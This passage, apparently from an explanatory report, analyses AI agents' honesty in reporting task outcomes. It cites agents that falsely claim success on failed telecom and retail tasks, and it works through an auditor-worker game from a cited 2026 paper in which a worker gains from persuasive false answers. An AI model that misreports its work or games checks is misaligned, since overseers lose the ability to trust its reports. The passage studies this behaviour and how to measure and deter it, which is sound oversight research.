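Part of the gap between telecom and retail arose because agents succeeded more often in telecom. If they had misreported telecom failures at the retail rate of 47%, about 5% of their telecom success claims would have been false. The rest of the gap, from 5% to 0.4%, arose because they also reported failures more honestly in telecom. The customer's view of the phone may or may not explain this difference in honesty.

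In the migration, the shop could run on the new table for a month and keep the old one as a read-only copy. Staff looking up customers would probably notice if 4,000 were missing. They might not notice if a few who rarely order were missing, so B would still have a reason to compare the customer numbers before the old table is deleted.

Software can take the customer's place if it can test the result. Anthropic's *Best practices* for its coding agent, Claude Code, recommends giving the agent a check that passes or fails, such as a test or a screenshot to compare. Without one, the agent stops when the work looks done, and the user has to find the mistakes.

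### Does a checker make the worker careless?

So far, q has been a fixed number, but the worker may behave differently when it expects a check. In Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, a worker chooses how often to answer honestly, and an auditor chooses how often to check. The worker gets an extra benefit Ω from a persuasive false answer but loses D, the difference between its normal reward and the punishment, if the auditor catches it. The auditor earns R for a catch, pays A for each audit, and loses W for wrongly accusing an honest worker. Neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone when:

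share of honest answers = (R − A) / (R + W)

share of answers audited = Ω / D

Suppose R is 10, A is 1, W is 2, Ω is 1 and D is 5. The worker is then honest 75% of the time and the auditor checks 20% of answers. Doubling the punishment D to 10 halves the auditing to 10% but leaves honesty at 75%. The harsher punishment makes lying less attractive, so the auditor has less reason to check, and the reduced checking cancels out the deterrent. Lowering the audit cost A does increase honesty in this model. If A falls to 0.4, the worker is honest 80% of the time.

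This balance is generally unstable, so Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the rewards during training. With small coding models, their method reduced false answers on programming benchmarks by up to 52%. This result comes from training a worker and an auditor together, so it doesn't show how an already trained agent reacts when told that a teammate will review its work.

Punishment gives the worker in this game a reason to be honest. If the checker quietly repairs every mistake it finds, the worker may have less reason to be careful, because a check that catches 80% of errors leaves only a fifth of them to affect the outcome. If the worker became so careless that false claims rose from 7% to 35% of its claims, 7% of its claims would be false and still get past the check. The team would then be checking and repairing work without becoming any more reliable.

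We don't yet know whether AI agents relax in this way. Researchers could test it by giving agents the same task, telling only some of them that their work will be reviewed, and comparing the work before anyone reviews it. Meanwhile, a team can reduce the danger by returning faulty work to the agent that produced it and recording the error, so that a caught mistake still has consequences for that agent. The team should also measure q again after introducing a check, because the old figure was measured when the worker didn't expect one.
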